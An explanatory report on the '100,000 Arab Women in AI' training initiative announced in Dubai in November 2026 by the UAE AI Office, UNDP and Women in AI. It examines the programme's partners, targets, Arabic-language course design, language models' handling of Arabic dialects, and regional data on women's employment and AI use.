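# The "100,000 Arab Women in AI" initiative of the UAE, UNDP and Women in AI

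## What was announced, and who is behind it?

"100,000 Arab Women in AI" is a three-year initiative to teach artificial intelligence (AI) skills to 100,000 women in 20 Arab countries. The federal Artificial Intelligence Office of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced it in November 2026 with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Women in AI, a nonprofit that works to raise the share of women in the field. The plan has three tracks: training, support for startups, and policy. It is only weeks old and has no results yet.

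The initiative was announced in Dubai at the Arab Forum for Women in AI. The Dubai Future Foundation hosted the forum during its Dubai Future Week, and Dubai's crown prince chairs the foundation's board of trustees. The fullest account is Al Bayan's *مبادرة لتمكين 100 ألف امرأة عربية في 20 دولة خلال 3 سنوات* (2026), published on the evening of 20 November. Emarat Al Youm published *مكتب الذكاء الاصطناعي يطلق مبادرة لتمكين 100 ألف امرأة عربية* (2026), a text from the state news agency WAM, the same evening. The two articles overlap almost word for word, so they count as one official account, not two independent ones.

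The news dates from 20 November, but the launch may have been earlier, because neither newspaper gave the day of the forum. Dubai Media Office's *Under Hamdan bin Mohammed’s directives, Dubai Future Week to be held* dates the week to 18 to 21 November, and both newspapers were writing about the forum in the past tense by the evening of the 20th, so it took place on Wednesday 18, Thursday 19 or Friday 20 November. News agencies normally publish a story like this on the day or the day after, which favours the 19th or the 20th, but this is a guess based on usual practice. Emarat Al Youm's *خلوة الذكاء الاصطناعي تستعرض توجهات دبي المستقبلية* (2026) covers another AI event held on the 18th, the AI Retreat 2026, which reviewed Dubai's own progress and is easy to confuse with the forum.

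### The three partners

The AI Office works under Omar Sultan Al Olama, who has been minister of state for AI since the UAE created the post in 2017. At least until late 2025, its full name was the Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office, which describes its remit fairly well. Much of its work consists of agreements with companies and international bodies. Its work also includes training. It has a capacity-building section, and in October 2025 it joined Google in announcing courses for people of all ages and professions across the UAE, as Digital Watch's *UAE and Google launch ‘AI for All’ national skills initiative* describes. The new initiative, however, covers 20 countries, and in the 19 outside the UAE the office has no authority and needs someone else's network.

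UNDP is the UN's development agency and works in about 170 countries. Its Regional Bureau for Arab States runs cross-border projects alongside the work of its country offices. The bureau's record is decent but not spectacular. UNDP's *Regional programme document for the Arab States (2026–2029)* (2025) summarises an independent review, from October 2023, of the previous regional programme. The reviewers saw early signs of impact in a few areas, including the digital divide. They judged efficiency adequate despite shortages of money and staff capacity, and thought that lasting results would depend on stronger local ownership and better fundraising. These findings are awkward for a bureau about to take on 100,000 trainees, though they concern a whole regional programme rather than a course.

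The bureau also has a second AI skills effort. UNDP's web page *Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence Portfolio* describes a US$37 million initiative for 2025 to 2028 with Qatar's communications ministry, the Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo and others. One part would spread the Qatar Digital Academy's skills framework across the region. Women in the same countries could presumably qualify for both efforts, but the page does not explain how the two are related.

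The third partner, Women in AI, is much smaller. Hanan Salam, Caroline Lair and Moojan Asghari founded it in Paris in 2016, and it began as a Facebook group. Women in AI claims more than 8,000 members in 140 countries on its undated "about" page, while a profile by the Women Leaders Institute gives a figure of over 13,000 in 150. The higher figure is probably more recent. Even by that count, the initiative would have to reach nearly eight times as many women in one region in three years as Women in AI has gathered worldwide in a decade. An online course can grow faster than a community, but the size of the gap makes it unlikely that Women in AI could supply the teaching from its own membership.

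Women in AI's regional structure is also new. In August 2025 it named Yasmin Al Enazi, a robotics engineer who had started its UAE chapter, as head of the Middle East (Women in AI, 2025). By October it was introducing a "newly established" regional team of six. Most of them have other jobs. Al Enazi runs an innovation hub at the company Maxbyte Technologies, the team's adviser is head of data and AI at L'Oréal Middle East, and its partnerships lead works for a consulting firm. Maysam AlAbbadi, the team's head of entrepreneurship, does have relevant experience, having trained or advised more than 490 startups.

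Women in AI has national chapters below the regional team. The UAE chapter has run bootcamps, technical workshops and mentoring, and Women in AI says its network includes more than 500 women and "allies". There is also a chapter in Morocco, and iAfrica reported that the country's minister delegate for digital transition was due to open its launch summit.

When Latifa Al Shehi became the UAE chapter's ambassador (the group's word for a chapter head) in August 2025, she was also chief AI officer at the UAE's Ministry of Investment. She spoke at the forum in November. Her government role means the nonprofit partner is not fully independent of the government that launched the initiative, though such overlaps are common in a small professional world and may well help the work.

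### What the officials gave as its purpose

Al Olama presented the initiative as an investment in the region's future. According to Al Bayan, he argued that AI's direction depends on the people who build it and the variety of their experience, as well as on technical progress. More women in the field would therefore bring in ideas it now lacks. He wanted the initiative to prepare a new generation of Arab leaders and experts who can help build AI.

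Zeina Ali-Ahmad, UNDP's deputy regional director for Arab States, focused on who shares in the gains from AI, whereas Al Olama focused mostly on talent and innovation. She said that AI is changing Arab economies quickly and that women need to help lead that change if every group in society is to benefit. She spoke of widening women's opportunities across the region through skills, entrepreneurship and a say in policy. The two arguments are compatible, but a programme based on talent would first admit the most promising engineers, while one based on fair shares would start with the women who would otherwise be left out.

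Mariam Al Mansoori, who heads capacity building at the AI Office, came closer to describing a typical trainee. She told one of the panels that training matters because it turns knowledge into practical skill and lets people use AI in their own line of work. This describes AI users, such as accountants or nurses who apply AI tools in their jobs. The makers of AI whom Al Olama described are specialists, who build or maintain the systems. Specialists take far longer to train, so training 100,000 of them would be a very different achievement from training 100,000 users. Officials described both groups at the same event, and none of them promised the women jobs in the published remarks.

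The forum had two panels. A UNDP programme manager chaired the first, on women's role in the Arab AI economy. Besides Al Mansoori, it included Fadi Salem, who directs policy research at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, and a public policy official from Meta. In the second, women who run companies and organisations described their own AI products. The audience included investors, academics and technology firms. Al Bayan listed Meta and the school as participants in a discussion, not as partners, and did not report that either was contributing money, software or teaching. The organisers also set out the partners' commitments and next steps, but the newspaper gave no details.

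### Which 20 countries?

Neither the UAE's announcement nor UNDP's portfolio page lists the countries. The number gives them away, though. The Arab League has 22 members, and UNDP counts 20 of them as its Arab States region. In a footnote to the regional programme document, UNDP explains the difference: Mauritania and Comoros belong to its Africa Bureau. Taking those two from the League's membership leaves this list:

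- in Africa: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Libya, Morocco, Somalia, Sudan and Tunisia;
- in Asia: Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, the UAE and Yemen.

Mauritania and the Comoros are absent because of how UNDP divides the world among its bureaus. There is no sign that anyone considered the needs of women in those countries and decided to leave them out.

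Conditions for running a course vary widely among the remaining countries. The human development index combines income, schooling and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2022 the UAE scored 0.937, among the highest in the world, and Somalia scored 0.380, the lowest. UNDP estimates that 30 per cent of the region's people live in areas affected by conflict. In Iraq and Palestine, access to electricity is officially above 97 per cent, but some communities go days or weeks without power, so online lessons may not load there.

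### Who leads, and how old is the plan?

The partners' own accounts differ on who leads the initiative. Gulf Daily News' *New initiative to empower 100,000 Arab women in AI* (2026), the English version of the launch announcement, says the AI Office launched it "in partnership with" UNDP and Women in AI. UNDP's portfolio page describes a three-year programme with the same target, number of countries and three tracks, but says it is "led by" UNDP's Regional Bureau for Arab States in partnership with Women in AI. The AI Office does not appear in that description or in the list of partners at the foot of the page, which includes Qatar's communications ministry and Abu Dhabi Ports Group.

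UNDP probably wrote the page before the launch. It writes there that a policy forum in Doha on 1–2 September 2026 "will move" an earlier framework into action, so it must have drafted at least that passage before September. It also refers to November 2025 as past and quotes an investment total for 2025, which suggests that the text dates from the first eight months of 2026. Organisations often update web pages piecemeal, so someone could have added the paragraph on women later without updating the sentence about Doha. But an editor who added it after the November launch would surely have mentioned the government that had just launched the programme.

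The number 20 points the same way. A government planning an initiative for Arab women from scratch would have had no obvious reason to leave out two members of the Arab League, whereas for UNDP's regional bureau 20 is simply the size of its territory. Put together, the evidence suggests that UNDP and Women in AI drew up the programme, and that the AI Office came in later as its government sponsor and gave it a public launch. It is also possible that the office took part from the start and UNDP left it off the page. The two had been working together for years by then, as the order of events makes clear:

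- February 2024: at the World Government Summit in Dubai, the AI Office and UNDP signed an agreement on AI that, according to UNDP (2024), included training in data science and machine learning. The agency's summary of it contains no target for women.
- September 2024: in New York, the UAE and UNDP opened AI4SD, an online platform with free AI models, data and training materials for the Arab region, as UNDP (2024) announced.
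- August to October 2025: Women in AI appointed its Middle East head and formed the regional team.
- Probably between January and August 2026: UNDP described the programme for 100,000 women on its website, with itself as leader.
- 18, 19 or 20 November 2026: the partners announced the initiative at the forum in Dubai.
- 20 November 2026: WAM and the newspapers reported it, with the AI Office as leader.

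At the forum, Ali-Ahmad described UNDP as working "in cooperation with" the AI Office and Women in AI. The membership of the partnership is therefore clear, but who is accountable for the initiative is not. UNDP reports to an executive board of member governments and sends it documents with targets and evaluation plans. The AI Office reports to the UAE government. Which of the two is accountable would matter a good deal if the initiative fell short in, say, Sudan or Yemen.

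None of the three partners seems to have made a further public statement about the initiative between 20 November and 5 December 2026.

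## What is the programme meant to do, and what is still unknown?

Newspaper reports of the launch give a total target of 100,000 women but no figures for the three tracks. According to its portfolio page, UNDP plans to train 99,000 women through courses and to support another 1,000 women, with around 200 ventures, in building companies. The page gives no target number for the policy track. UNDP seems to have written the page some months before the launch, so the partners may have changed the split since.

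The two numbers add up to 100,000 different women only if no woman is counted in both. Al Bayan described the tracks as a route from learning AI skills to using them in innovation and business, and a founder who had first taken the course would fit that description. If the partners count her twice, the initiative could meet its target with slightly fewer than 100,000 women.

### Training: users or specialists?

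UNDP calls the training a "three-tier, Arabic-first learning pathway" but does not name the tiers or say how many women should reach each one. Three-tier courses usually start with an introduction, move on to practical use and end with technical work. If this one does too, the "women in AI" it trains will have quite different skills depending on the tier they reach.

Officials at the forum spoke of both AI users and AI specialists. A competent user knows when to check a chatbot's figures, while a specialist can prepare data, train or adapt models, test them and keep them running. An AI founder starts a company based on AI. She has to find customers and money, and may well leave the programming to a colleague. By these definitions, the bottom tier would produce beginners who know what the tools are for, and the middle tier would produce competent users. Only the top tier could produce specialists,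 and they would probably be junior. Gulf Daily News wrote of "advanced" AI skills, which fits the top tier but would be an odd way to describe an introductory course.

Existing AI courses for women vary widely. The AI School that UN Women runs in Asia and the Pacific is open to officials, teachers, journalists and youth groups, some of whom describe starting from "zero level". It has had more than 2,000 participants since May 2024, most of whom would presumably count as users. Meem Foundation's *Who we support* describes a course that is harder to classify. The freelance platform Ureed designed it to teach 100 women from the northern emirates of the UAE, over eight weeks, how to label data, which means tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. Labelling is part of building AI, but labellers do not design or run the system. A 20-week certificate in AI from the training company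 ZAKA is the closest of the three to specialist training. Khan's *Emirati, Arab women sharpen AI skills* reports that 70 Emirati and Arab women completed it.

The initiative would have to train 33,000 women a year, or more than 470 groups the size of ZAKA's. Even if only a tenth of the trainees received training as in-depth as ZAKA's, the partners would need 47 such groups every year. Most of the 99,000 will therefore almost certainly become users of AI rather than engineers. That is a reasonable aim, and probably a more useful one for most women.

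The definition of "trained" matters just as much. UNDP already runs an online Future Skills Academy for the region with a Dubai foundation and the course company Coursera. UNDP's *Promising results of the future skills academy one month after launch* (2025) lists nearly 49,000 videos viewed and over 31,700 reading materials opened among the results. These figures measure activity and don't show how many people learned to do something new. The new initiative could count a woman as trained when she registers, when she finishes a tier or when she passes a test. The three counts would differ a lot, because most people who enrol in large online courses never finish them.

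UNDP's wording is "99,000 women trained", which should mean that each woman is counted once, even if she finishes all three tiers. If the programme counted completions instead, it could report 99,000 after training only 33,000 women in all three tiers.

### Startups: five women to a venture

UNDP lists accelerator cohorts, mentorship, seed grants and "biannual Financing Exhibitions" as support for the founders. An accelerator gives a group of young companies mentoring and introductions for a fixed period, and sometimes money. A seed grant is a small early payment that the company doesn't repay or give up a share for. The exhibitions are presumably events where founders meet investors. If "biannual" means twice a year, there would be six exhibitions in three years, with about 33 ventures at each if every venture appeared once.

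A thousand women in 200 ventures is an average of five per venture, while new companies often have two or three founders and many have only one. UNDP may be counting women employees as well as founders, or including women who receive only mentoring. It may also expect women to join individually with their own ideas, then drop the ideas that don't work and form teams around the rest, so that 1,000 entrants form 200 companies. These would be different programmes, and the number of actual AI founders could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,000.

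It is also unclear how much a venture must use AI to qualify. Al Bayan referred to companies based on "advanced technologies", a broader term than AI that could include a robotics or payments firm.

UNDP has another scheme, with the Arab Federation for Digital Economy, that helps digital companies with a tested product and customers expand across borders. Seed grants suit much younger companies, so a venture from the women's programme could in principle move on to that scheme, but UNDP does not mention any link between the two.

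### Policy: reports, models and meetings

The policy track consists of yearly regional data reports, model policy frameworks and national policy dialogues. The frameworks are templates that governments can adapt, and the dialogues are meetings about what a country should do, but neither obliges a government to change anything.

The data reports may be the most useful of the three. In its regional programme document, UNDP notes significant gaps in the region's data, especially on women's empowerment, which make progress hard to track. Three yearly reports would not fill all these gaps, but if the first came out before the courses began, it could record how many women work in AI in each country and give the partners a baseline for later figures.

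### What would "Arabic-first" involve?

UNDP does not explain the term. It seems to mean that courses are written in Arabic from the start rather than translated from English. This would open the lower tiers to many women who could not follow a course in English. It would help less in the higher tiers, because programming languages use English keywords and much of the technical documentation is in English. Universities in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia have also long taught science largely in French, so some women there may know French technical terms better than Arabic ones.

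The partners would also have to choose which Arabic to use. People across the region read and write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of schools and news, but at home they speak dialects that differ from it and from one another. Standard Arabic is the obvious choice for written lessons, but it is less comfortable for conversation and for women with little schooling. Spoken lessons in dialect would be friendlier but harder to use across the region. Many viewers in Kuwait, for example, would struggle to follow a video in Moroccan Arabic.

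Another problem is that the students must practise on AI models, which handle some kinds of Arabic better than others. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested how well a range of language models translate between English and 16 varieties of Arabic. Most did well in standard Arabic, but many could not reliably write in the requested dialect. They were better at reading dialect, and most could translate it into good English. A model would therefore probably understand a question in a student's own dialect, but it might answer in standard Arabic.

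Telling the model which dialect to use helps. Jon and colleagues scored translations by their overlap with a human version, on a scale from 0 to 100 where anything under 10 is usually unusable. When the instruction named the dialect, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rose from 6.0 to 23.6 for Egyptian but only from 2.6 to 7.6 for Tunisian. These scores are too harsh, because dialects have no fixed spelling and a good translation can look quite unlike the human one. In a manual check of 100 Egyptian sentences, the same model scored about 96 out of 100 for both accuracy and sounding Egyptian. EuroLLM, a smaller European model, scored 93 for accuracy but only 36 for sounding Egyptian.

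They also found that when the English did not specify a person's sex, models tended to choose masculine forms in Arabic, which marks gender in verbs and adjectives. One model, Command R, often chose feminine forms. An AI tutor with the masculine tendency would address the women taking the course as men unless the course designers told it not to.

Tests of understanding show smaller gaps:

- Most models in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more accurate on dialogues in standard Arabic than in dialect, but the difference was "not drastic". They did worse on topics specific to one country.
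- Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Jev on Arabic*, found that one system, Jev, was between 0.35 and 7.94 percentage points less accurate in dialect than in standard Arabic, depending on the test.
- Almost all the models in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) scored a little lower when the questions were in a less prestigious dialect.
- Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, saw better results on Egyptian prompts than on Iraqi ones, though one group of human graders was more lenient than the other, which may account for part of the gap.
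- In medicine, nearly every model in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) was less accurate in Arabic than in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well in both.

Companies have released stronger models since many of these, and the newer ones are probably better at Arabic too. Overall, the evidence suggests current models are good enough for a course in standard Arabic. Practice would go more smoothly in the Cairo dialect than in the Tunis dialect. The medical result is a reason to teach users such as nurses to check answers against another source, though that is good advice in any language.

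An "Arabic-first" programme may also leave some women out. Many women in Iraq and Syria grow up speaking Kurdish, and many in Morocco and Algeria speak Amazigh (Berber) languages. Somali is the main language of Somalia, and most people in Djibouti speak Somali or Afar at home. Some of these women learned to read Arabic well at school, while others can hardly read it. The initiative's name refers to Arab women, but UNDP writes of women "across 20 Arab States", which would include a Kurdish woman in Erbil. If she reads little Arabic, whether she can follow a course will depend on which other languages the programme adds, if any.

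### How big is 100,000?

Spread evenly over time and countries, UNDP's targets come to this:

| | Three-year total | Per year | Average per country | Per country per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in training | 99,000 | 33,000 | 4,950 | 1,650 |
| Women in the startup track | 1,000 | 333 | 50 | 17 |
| Ventures | about 200 | 67 | 10 | 3 |

The training target of 99,000 is a big step up for UNDP. According to UNDP's *Women in the knowledge project drive knowledge and skills*, nearly 10,000 learners in the region benefited from its future-skills education between November 2023 and October 2024, and half of them were women. The initiative would need to train more than six times as many women every year. UNDP had already raised its ambitions by then, though. Its Future Skills Academy aimed to reach 25,000 learners in 2025 and 10 million by 2030, far more than the initiative's target.

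The initiative is also small relative to the population. The 20 countries have roughly 490 million people, of whom perhaps 150 million are women aged 15 to 64. On these rough estimates, the initiative would reach about 0.07 per cent of working-age women, or one in 1,500. UNDP counts about 110 million people aged 15 to 29 in the region. If half are women and every place went to someone in that age group, 100,000 places would cover one young woman in 550. A programme of this size could matter a good deal to the women in it, and perhaps to a small field such as AI engineering, but it could not noticeably change a national employment rate.

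The averages do not show how places would be divided between countries, or whether the division would be fair. Egypt has around 118 million people and Djibouti about 1.2 million. If the partners divided the 100,000 places by population, Egypt would get about 24,000 places and 48 of the 200 ventures, while Djibouti would get about 245 places and half a venture. If they divided the places equally, each country would get 5,000, and a woman in Djibouti would have nearly 100 times the chance of getting one as a woman in Egypt. Neither rule looks right on its own. An obvious compromise would be to give each country a minimum and divide the rest by population.

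If the partners set no shares, places will go to whoever signs up first. That would favour women with good internet connections and free time, in a region where UNDP puts internet use at 83 per cent in towns and 50 per cent in the countryside.

### What the partners have not made public

Organisers presented commitments and next steps at the forum, so the partners may have settled more than they have announced. As of 5 December 2026, however, the following do not appear to be public:

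- the budget, and who will pay;
- the curriculum, including what each tier teaches and which AI tools the women will use;
- the hours of study, and whether a teacher will be present for any of them;
- the entry rules, such as age, schooling, and whether foreign women living in the Gulf can apply;
- the definition of "trained";
- each country's share of the places;
- the start date of the courses;
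- the evaluation plan, including whether anyone will record the women's skills and work before they begin.

The start date affects how many women the partners must train each month. Emarat Al Youm reported that the initiative would reach its target over "the next three years". If that period began at the launch, it would end in about November 2029, and the partners would need to train 2,750 women a month. If the first course opened six months after the launch, with the same deadline, they would need to train 3,300 a month.

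The missing budget is the most serious gap, because the budget limits what kind of course is possible. UNDP gives budgets for two other regional programmes: US$37 million for the digital initiative with Qatar, and about US$8 million for the scheme for established digital companies. Neither sum belongs to the women's initiative, but as an illustration, US$8 million divided among 100,000 women would be $80 each, and US$37 million would be $370.

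Not all of that money would reach the classroom. If each of the 200 ventures received a seed grant of $10,000, a made-up but plausible figure, the grants would cost $2 million. The smaller budget would then leave about $1,500 for each class of 25 women, before any spending on policy work or administration. That might pay for access to an online course and a few sessions with a tutor. The larger budget would leave about $8,800 per class, and a teacher could stay for much longer.

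## How far behind are Arab women in AI, and how good are the figures?

UNDP justifies the programme with three figures about women's work and one about startup funding. Worldwide, women hold 22 per cent of AI roles and under 14 per cent of senior executive roles in AI, while only 18.4 per cent of women in the Arab States are in the labour force. UNDP gives no source for these three figures, and only the last is specifically about Arab women.

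### Women's share of AI work worldwide

The two AI figures almost certainly come from *AI's Missing Link* (2024), a data brief by Interface, a European technology policy think tank. The brief starts from 659 million career profiles that the company Revelio Labs gathered from public sources. It counts someone as "AI talent" if any past job title included a term such as "machine learning", or if the profile showed at least one of 11 skills, such as deep learning. Nearly 1.6 million people qualified, 63 per cent of them on skills alone. In about half of the skills matches, Revelio's software had inferred the skill from the rest of the profile.

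The 22 per cent figure is women's share of people who have AI skills or once had an AI job. A student who lists machine learning on her profile counts, even if she has never worked. UNDP is therefore imprecise when it describes these people as holding AI roles, though the number is a fair estimate of what Interface set out to measure.

The method would work less well in the Arab States. Revelio guesses each person's sex from the first name, using official name records. Interface warns that the guess is "essentially random" for uncommon names, and many Arabic names are probably uncommon in those records. Egypt is the only Arab country in Interface's table of data coverage, and the profiles cover about 15 per cent of Egypt's workforce.

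LinkedIn's newer figures are higher. Its analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries found that women held 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at other companies (Carrier Management, 2026). This doesn't mean that women have gained five or nine points since 2024, because LinkedIn's AI roles include data annotators, or labellers. About half of annotators are women, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), and annotators' median pay is $51,000, compared with a median listed pay of $223,000 for another job in the same analysis.

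Estimates for Germany show how much the method matters. Interface put women at 20.3 per cent of AI talent there in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, used LinkedIn data to put the share at 25.1 per cent in 2025. It also found that the ratio of men to women in most countries had hardly moved since 2016, so most of the difference must come from how the two sources count. "Between a fifth and a third" would be a safer description of women's share worldwide than 22 per cent.

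Later data agree better with the executive figure. Interface put women's share of executive posts at under 14 per cent in the summary of its brief and under 15 per cent in the body. In LinkedIn's 2026 analysis, women with AI backgrounds held 13 per cent of executive posts in the AI industry, compared with about 19 per cent for women in other industries. According to The Persistent, after LinkedIn allowed for differences such as country and type of role, women's share was nearly 10 percentage points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and around 15 points lower in top executive posts than in more junior ones.

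### Women in AI in the Arab States

There seems to be no figure for women's share of AI work across the whole region. Stanford HAI's LinkedIn data cover two of the 20 countries, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In 2025, women made up 33.2 per cent of AI talent in Saudi Arabia and 30.1 per cent in the UAE, similar to the 34.3 per cent in the United States and 30.3 per cent in the United Kingdom.

In the same report, 0.76 per cent of Saudi Arabia's female LinkedIn members counted as AI talent, compared with 0.48 per cent of male members. The shares were almost equal in the UAE, at 0.68 per cent for women and 0.72 per cent for men, while in the United States men were nearly twice as likely as women to qualify. Saudi women still made up only a third of the country's AI talent because so few of them were on LinkedIn. These figures imply that women were about 24 per cent of LinkedIn members in Saudi Arabia,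 31 per cent in the UAE and half in the United States.

If this is right, Saudi Arabia is short of women in professional life generally, and they are no scarcer in AI than in other fields. But two things may skew the comparison. Both Gulf countries employ very large numbers of foreign men, many in jobs unrelated to computing, which lowers the men's percentage. And where few women have a profile on the site, those who do are probably better educated than the average man there.

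Women's share of research is similar. Stanford HAI used data from the company Zeki on people who write AI papers, file patents or release models. Women were 32.3 per cent of this group in Saudi Arabia, the highest share among 21 countries, and 26.2 per cent in the UAE. These percentages work out at only about 1,100 women in Saudi Arabia and 800 in the UAE, so even a few hundred good specialists from the initiative's top tier would be a noticeable addition.

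Comparable data for the other 18 countries are lacking, and Gulf figures would be a poor substitute. Arab News' *‘A model the world should study’* (2026) reported that more than 666,000 women in Saudi Arabia had received training in data and AI in a single year, over six times the initiative's three-year target for all 20 countries. The case for outside help is presumably stronger in Sudan or Yemen, where nobody seems to have counted women in AI.

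### How many Arab women are in the labour force?

Labour force participation is the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one, so it does not measure skill. A woman who is studying, is looking after children full time or has given up looking for work counts as outside the labour force, even if she would like a job.

UNDP has published three different rates for women in the region:

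- 18.4 per cent, on the web page that describes the programme;
- 20 per cent, in its regional programme document, compared with 70 per cent for men in the region and 47 per cent for women worldwide;
- 26 per cent, in an article of March 2025 that cites the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

The highest rate probably refers to fewer countries. The ILO's "Arab States" region covers only western Asia, so it leaves out Egypt, Algeria and the rest of North Africa, where participation is mostly low. The 18.4 per cent figure is harder to explain because it has no source or year. Other organisations give figures close to 20 per cent. The UN's regional commission for western Asia also found that one woman in five was in the labour force, according to The Statesman's *UN report reveals gender gap in labour force participation in Arab region*. "About one in five" is the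 best short answer, and UNDP has good grounds for calling the rate the lowest in the world. *Female Labor Force Participation in the Middle East and North Africa* (Koettl, Gomez Tamayo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

The average combines countries with very different rates. In the table, the figures for Qatar, the UAE and Egypt are World Bank data from Arab Finance's *Top Female Labor Force Participation in Arab World in 2023* (2024). Saudi Arabia's is an ILO estimate in Mappr's *Mapped*, Jordan's is from Arab Center Washington DC's *Women at Work in the Arab World*, and Yemen's is from Arab Development Portal's *Labor and Employment*.

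| Country | Women in the labour force | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 64.1% | 2023 | Arab Finance |
| UAE | 55.4% | 2023 | Arab Finance |
| Saudi Arabia | 33.6% | 2025 | Mappr |
| Jordan | 17.5% (probably too high) | 2020 | Arab Center Washington DC |
| Egypt | 16.5% | 2023 | Arab Finance |
| Yemen | 6.2% | about 2022 | Arab Development Portal |

Jordan's figure may be women's share of all workers, not their participation rate. Arab Center Washington DC compares it with a world average of 39 per cent, which is too low for women's participation but about right for their share of all workers. If so, women's participation in Jordan is probably nearer 14 per cent, which would put Jordan below Egypt.

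In the Gulf, foreign workers raise the rates. Egypt Independent reported that Qatar's rate in 2018 was 37 per cent excluding foreign women. A course only for citizens of Qatar or the UAE would draw on a much smaller group of working women than one would expect from the headline rate.

The rate has changed most in Saudi Arabia, where it has almost doubled in 15 years, from 17.6 per cent in 2010. Arab News gives a higher figure for 2025, above 36 per cent, perhaps because it counts only Saudi citizens. The UN commission calculated in 2024 that at the current pace the region would need 115 years to close the gap between men and women. This estimate is useful for showing how slowly the regional average has changed, but it is a poor forecast for any one country.

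### Why do so many women graduate and so few work?

In most of the region, women graduate at rates similar to or higher than men's, according to the World Bank's *Women and Jobs*. A range often attributed to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, puts women at 34 to 57 per cent of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), depending on the Arab country. The range is several years old and does not separate computing from other subjects such as biology. Interface puts women at about 35 per cent of STEM students worldwide, so even the bottom of the Arab range is close to the global average.

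In many other regions, women's employment has risen with their education. Researchers disagree about why this has not happened in the Arab States. One explanation is that women have the wrong skills, because many trained for fields such as teaching that are already full. Another is that the economy creates too few good jobs for anyone. Arab Development Portal attributes the mismatch largely to economies stuck in low-value activities. A third explanation is that laws, transport, family duties and employers' attitudes keep qualified women from working.

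Low employment may also be one reason so many women are highly educated. The Week's *Here’s why Saudi Arabia produces the world’s largest share of women AI* (2026) argues that Saudi women turned to degrees and research partly because so many jobs were closed to them. In 2016, more than half had a degree, but most were not working. The state was also paying for many students to study abroad, and many of the women chose subjects such as computer science and robotics. On this account, the high number of women graduates is partly a result of women being shut out of jobs, and another qualification would not by itself lead to a job.

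The Saudi rise since then is the best evidence against an explanation based on skills alone. Women's participation rose quickly after the government lifted restrictions, and many women were already educated. But the government also set employment quotas and invested more in education, and household budgets may have changed, so the rise does not show which change mattered most.

Unemployment figures support the second explanation, a lack of jobs. UNDP's regional programme document notes that the unemployment rate among young women in the region is twice that among young men. These women are looking for work, so whatever keeps others at home has not stopped them. Some may lack the skills employers want, and a good AI course could help them, but others may be unemployed because there are too few jobs.

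The link between study and work is also weak in Europe. McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* found no relationship between women's share of STEM graduates in European countries and their share of the workforce. Women's share of technology jobs in Europe has been falling even as more of them graduate in STEM subjects. But most European women who avoid technology work in something else, while in Jordan or Egypt many graduates have no paid work at all.

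### Who is online, and who lives with conflict?

UNDP's regional programme document puts internet use at 64 per cent for women and 75 per cent for men. The figures come from the 2024 edition of a yearly report by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, so they are probably a little low by now. The urban-rural gap is three times as wide, at 33 percentage points. Rural women are therefore likely to be at a double disadvantage, although UNDP gives no figure for them.

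Poor coverage explains only a small part of this. UNDP estimates that mobile broadband networks reach 95 per cent of the region's population, but only 70 per cent use the internet. At least a quarter of the population is therefore covered but offline, which UNDP attributes to cost and a lack of digital skills. An online AI course would solve neither problem, because a woman must already be online to take it.

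Figures for internet use also include women with very limited access. An internet user is usually defined as someone who has been online in the past three months, on any device, so a woman who sends voice messages from her husband's phone counts. She might manage an introductory lesson on that phone, but she could hardly write and test code.

None of this puts the target of 100,000 women at risk. If the region has about 150 million women of working age and 64 per cent use the internet, some 96 million are online, or nearly a thousand for every place. The partners could therefore fill every place without reaching any women who are now offline.

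Conflict also limits reach. UNDP estimates that conflict and political instability affect about 163 million people in the region. That number and the 30 per cent living in conflict-affected areas come from a 2022 report. Wars began in Sudan and Gaza in 2023, so both figures may well be higher now. The region also has about 28.3 million internally displaced people and 10.7 million refugees, who together would be roughly 8 per cent of its population.

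An online course may be the only kind available to a woman who cannot travel safely. She would need lessons she can download when there is power and finish late without losing her place in the course. A course with fixed weekly sessions would suit someone in Amman much better than someone in Khartoum.

### Do women use AI less than men?

Women use generative AI less than men in most countries, though the gap is smaller than it was. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys from many countries with data on who visits AI websites. It found a gap in nearly every region, sector and occupation, and the gap remained when men and women had the same chance to try the tools. A later version covered 18 studies and more than 140,000 people. It found that women were about 20 per cent less likely than men to use generative AI, according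 to *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (Jackson, 2025).

Three of the researchers extended the work in 2026 to 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, gives the main result, that 47.8 per cent of men and 39.3 per cent of women had adopted the tools, a "relative gap of 22%". This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 20 per cent because the two have different bases. It means that men were 22 per cent more likely than women to use AI, or equivalently that women were 18 per cent less likely than men to use it. The researchers found that the gap had narrowed over time and then stayed at around 16 per cent from early 2025. Women also spent less time in the tools, and the difference was growing for the most advanced products.

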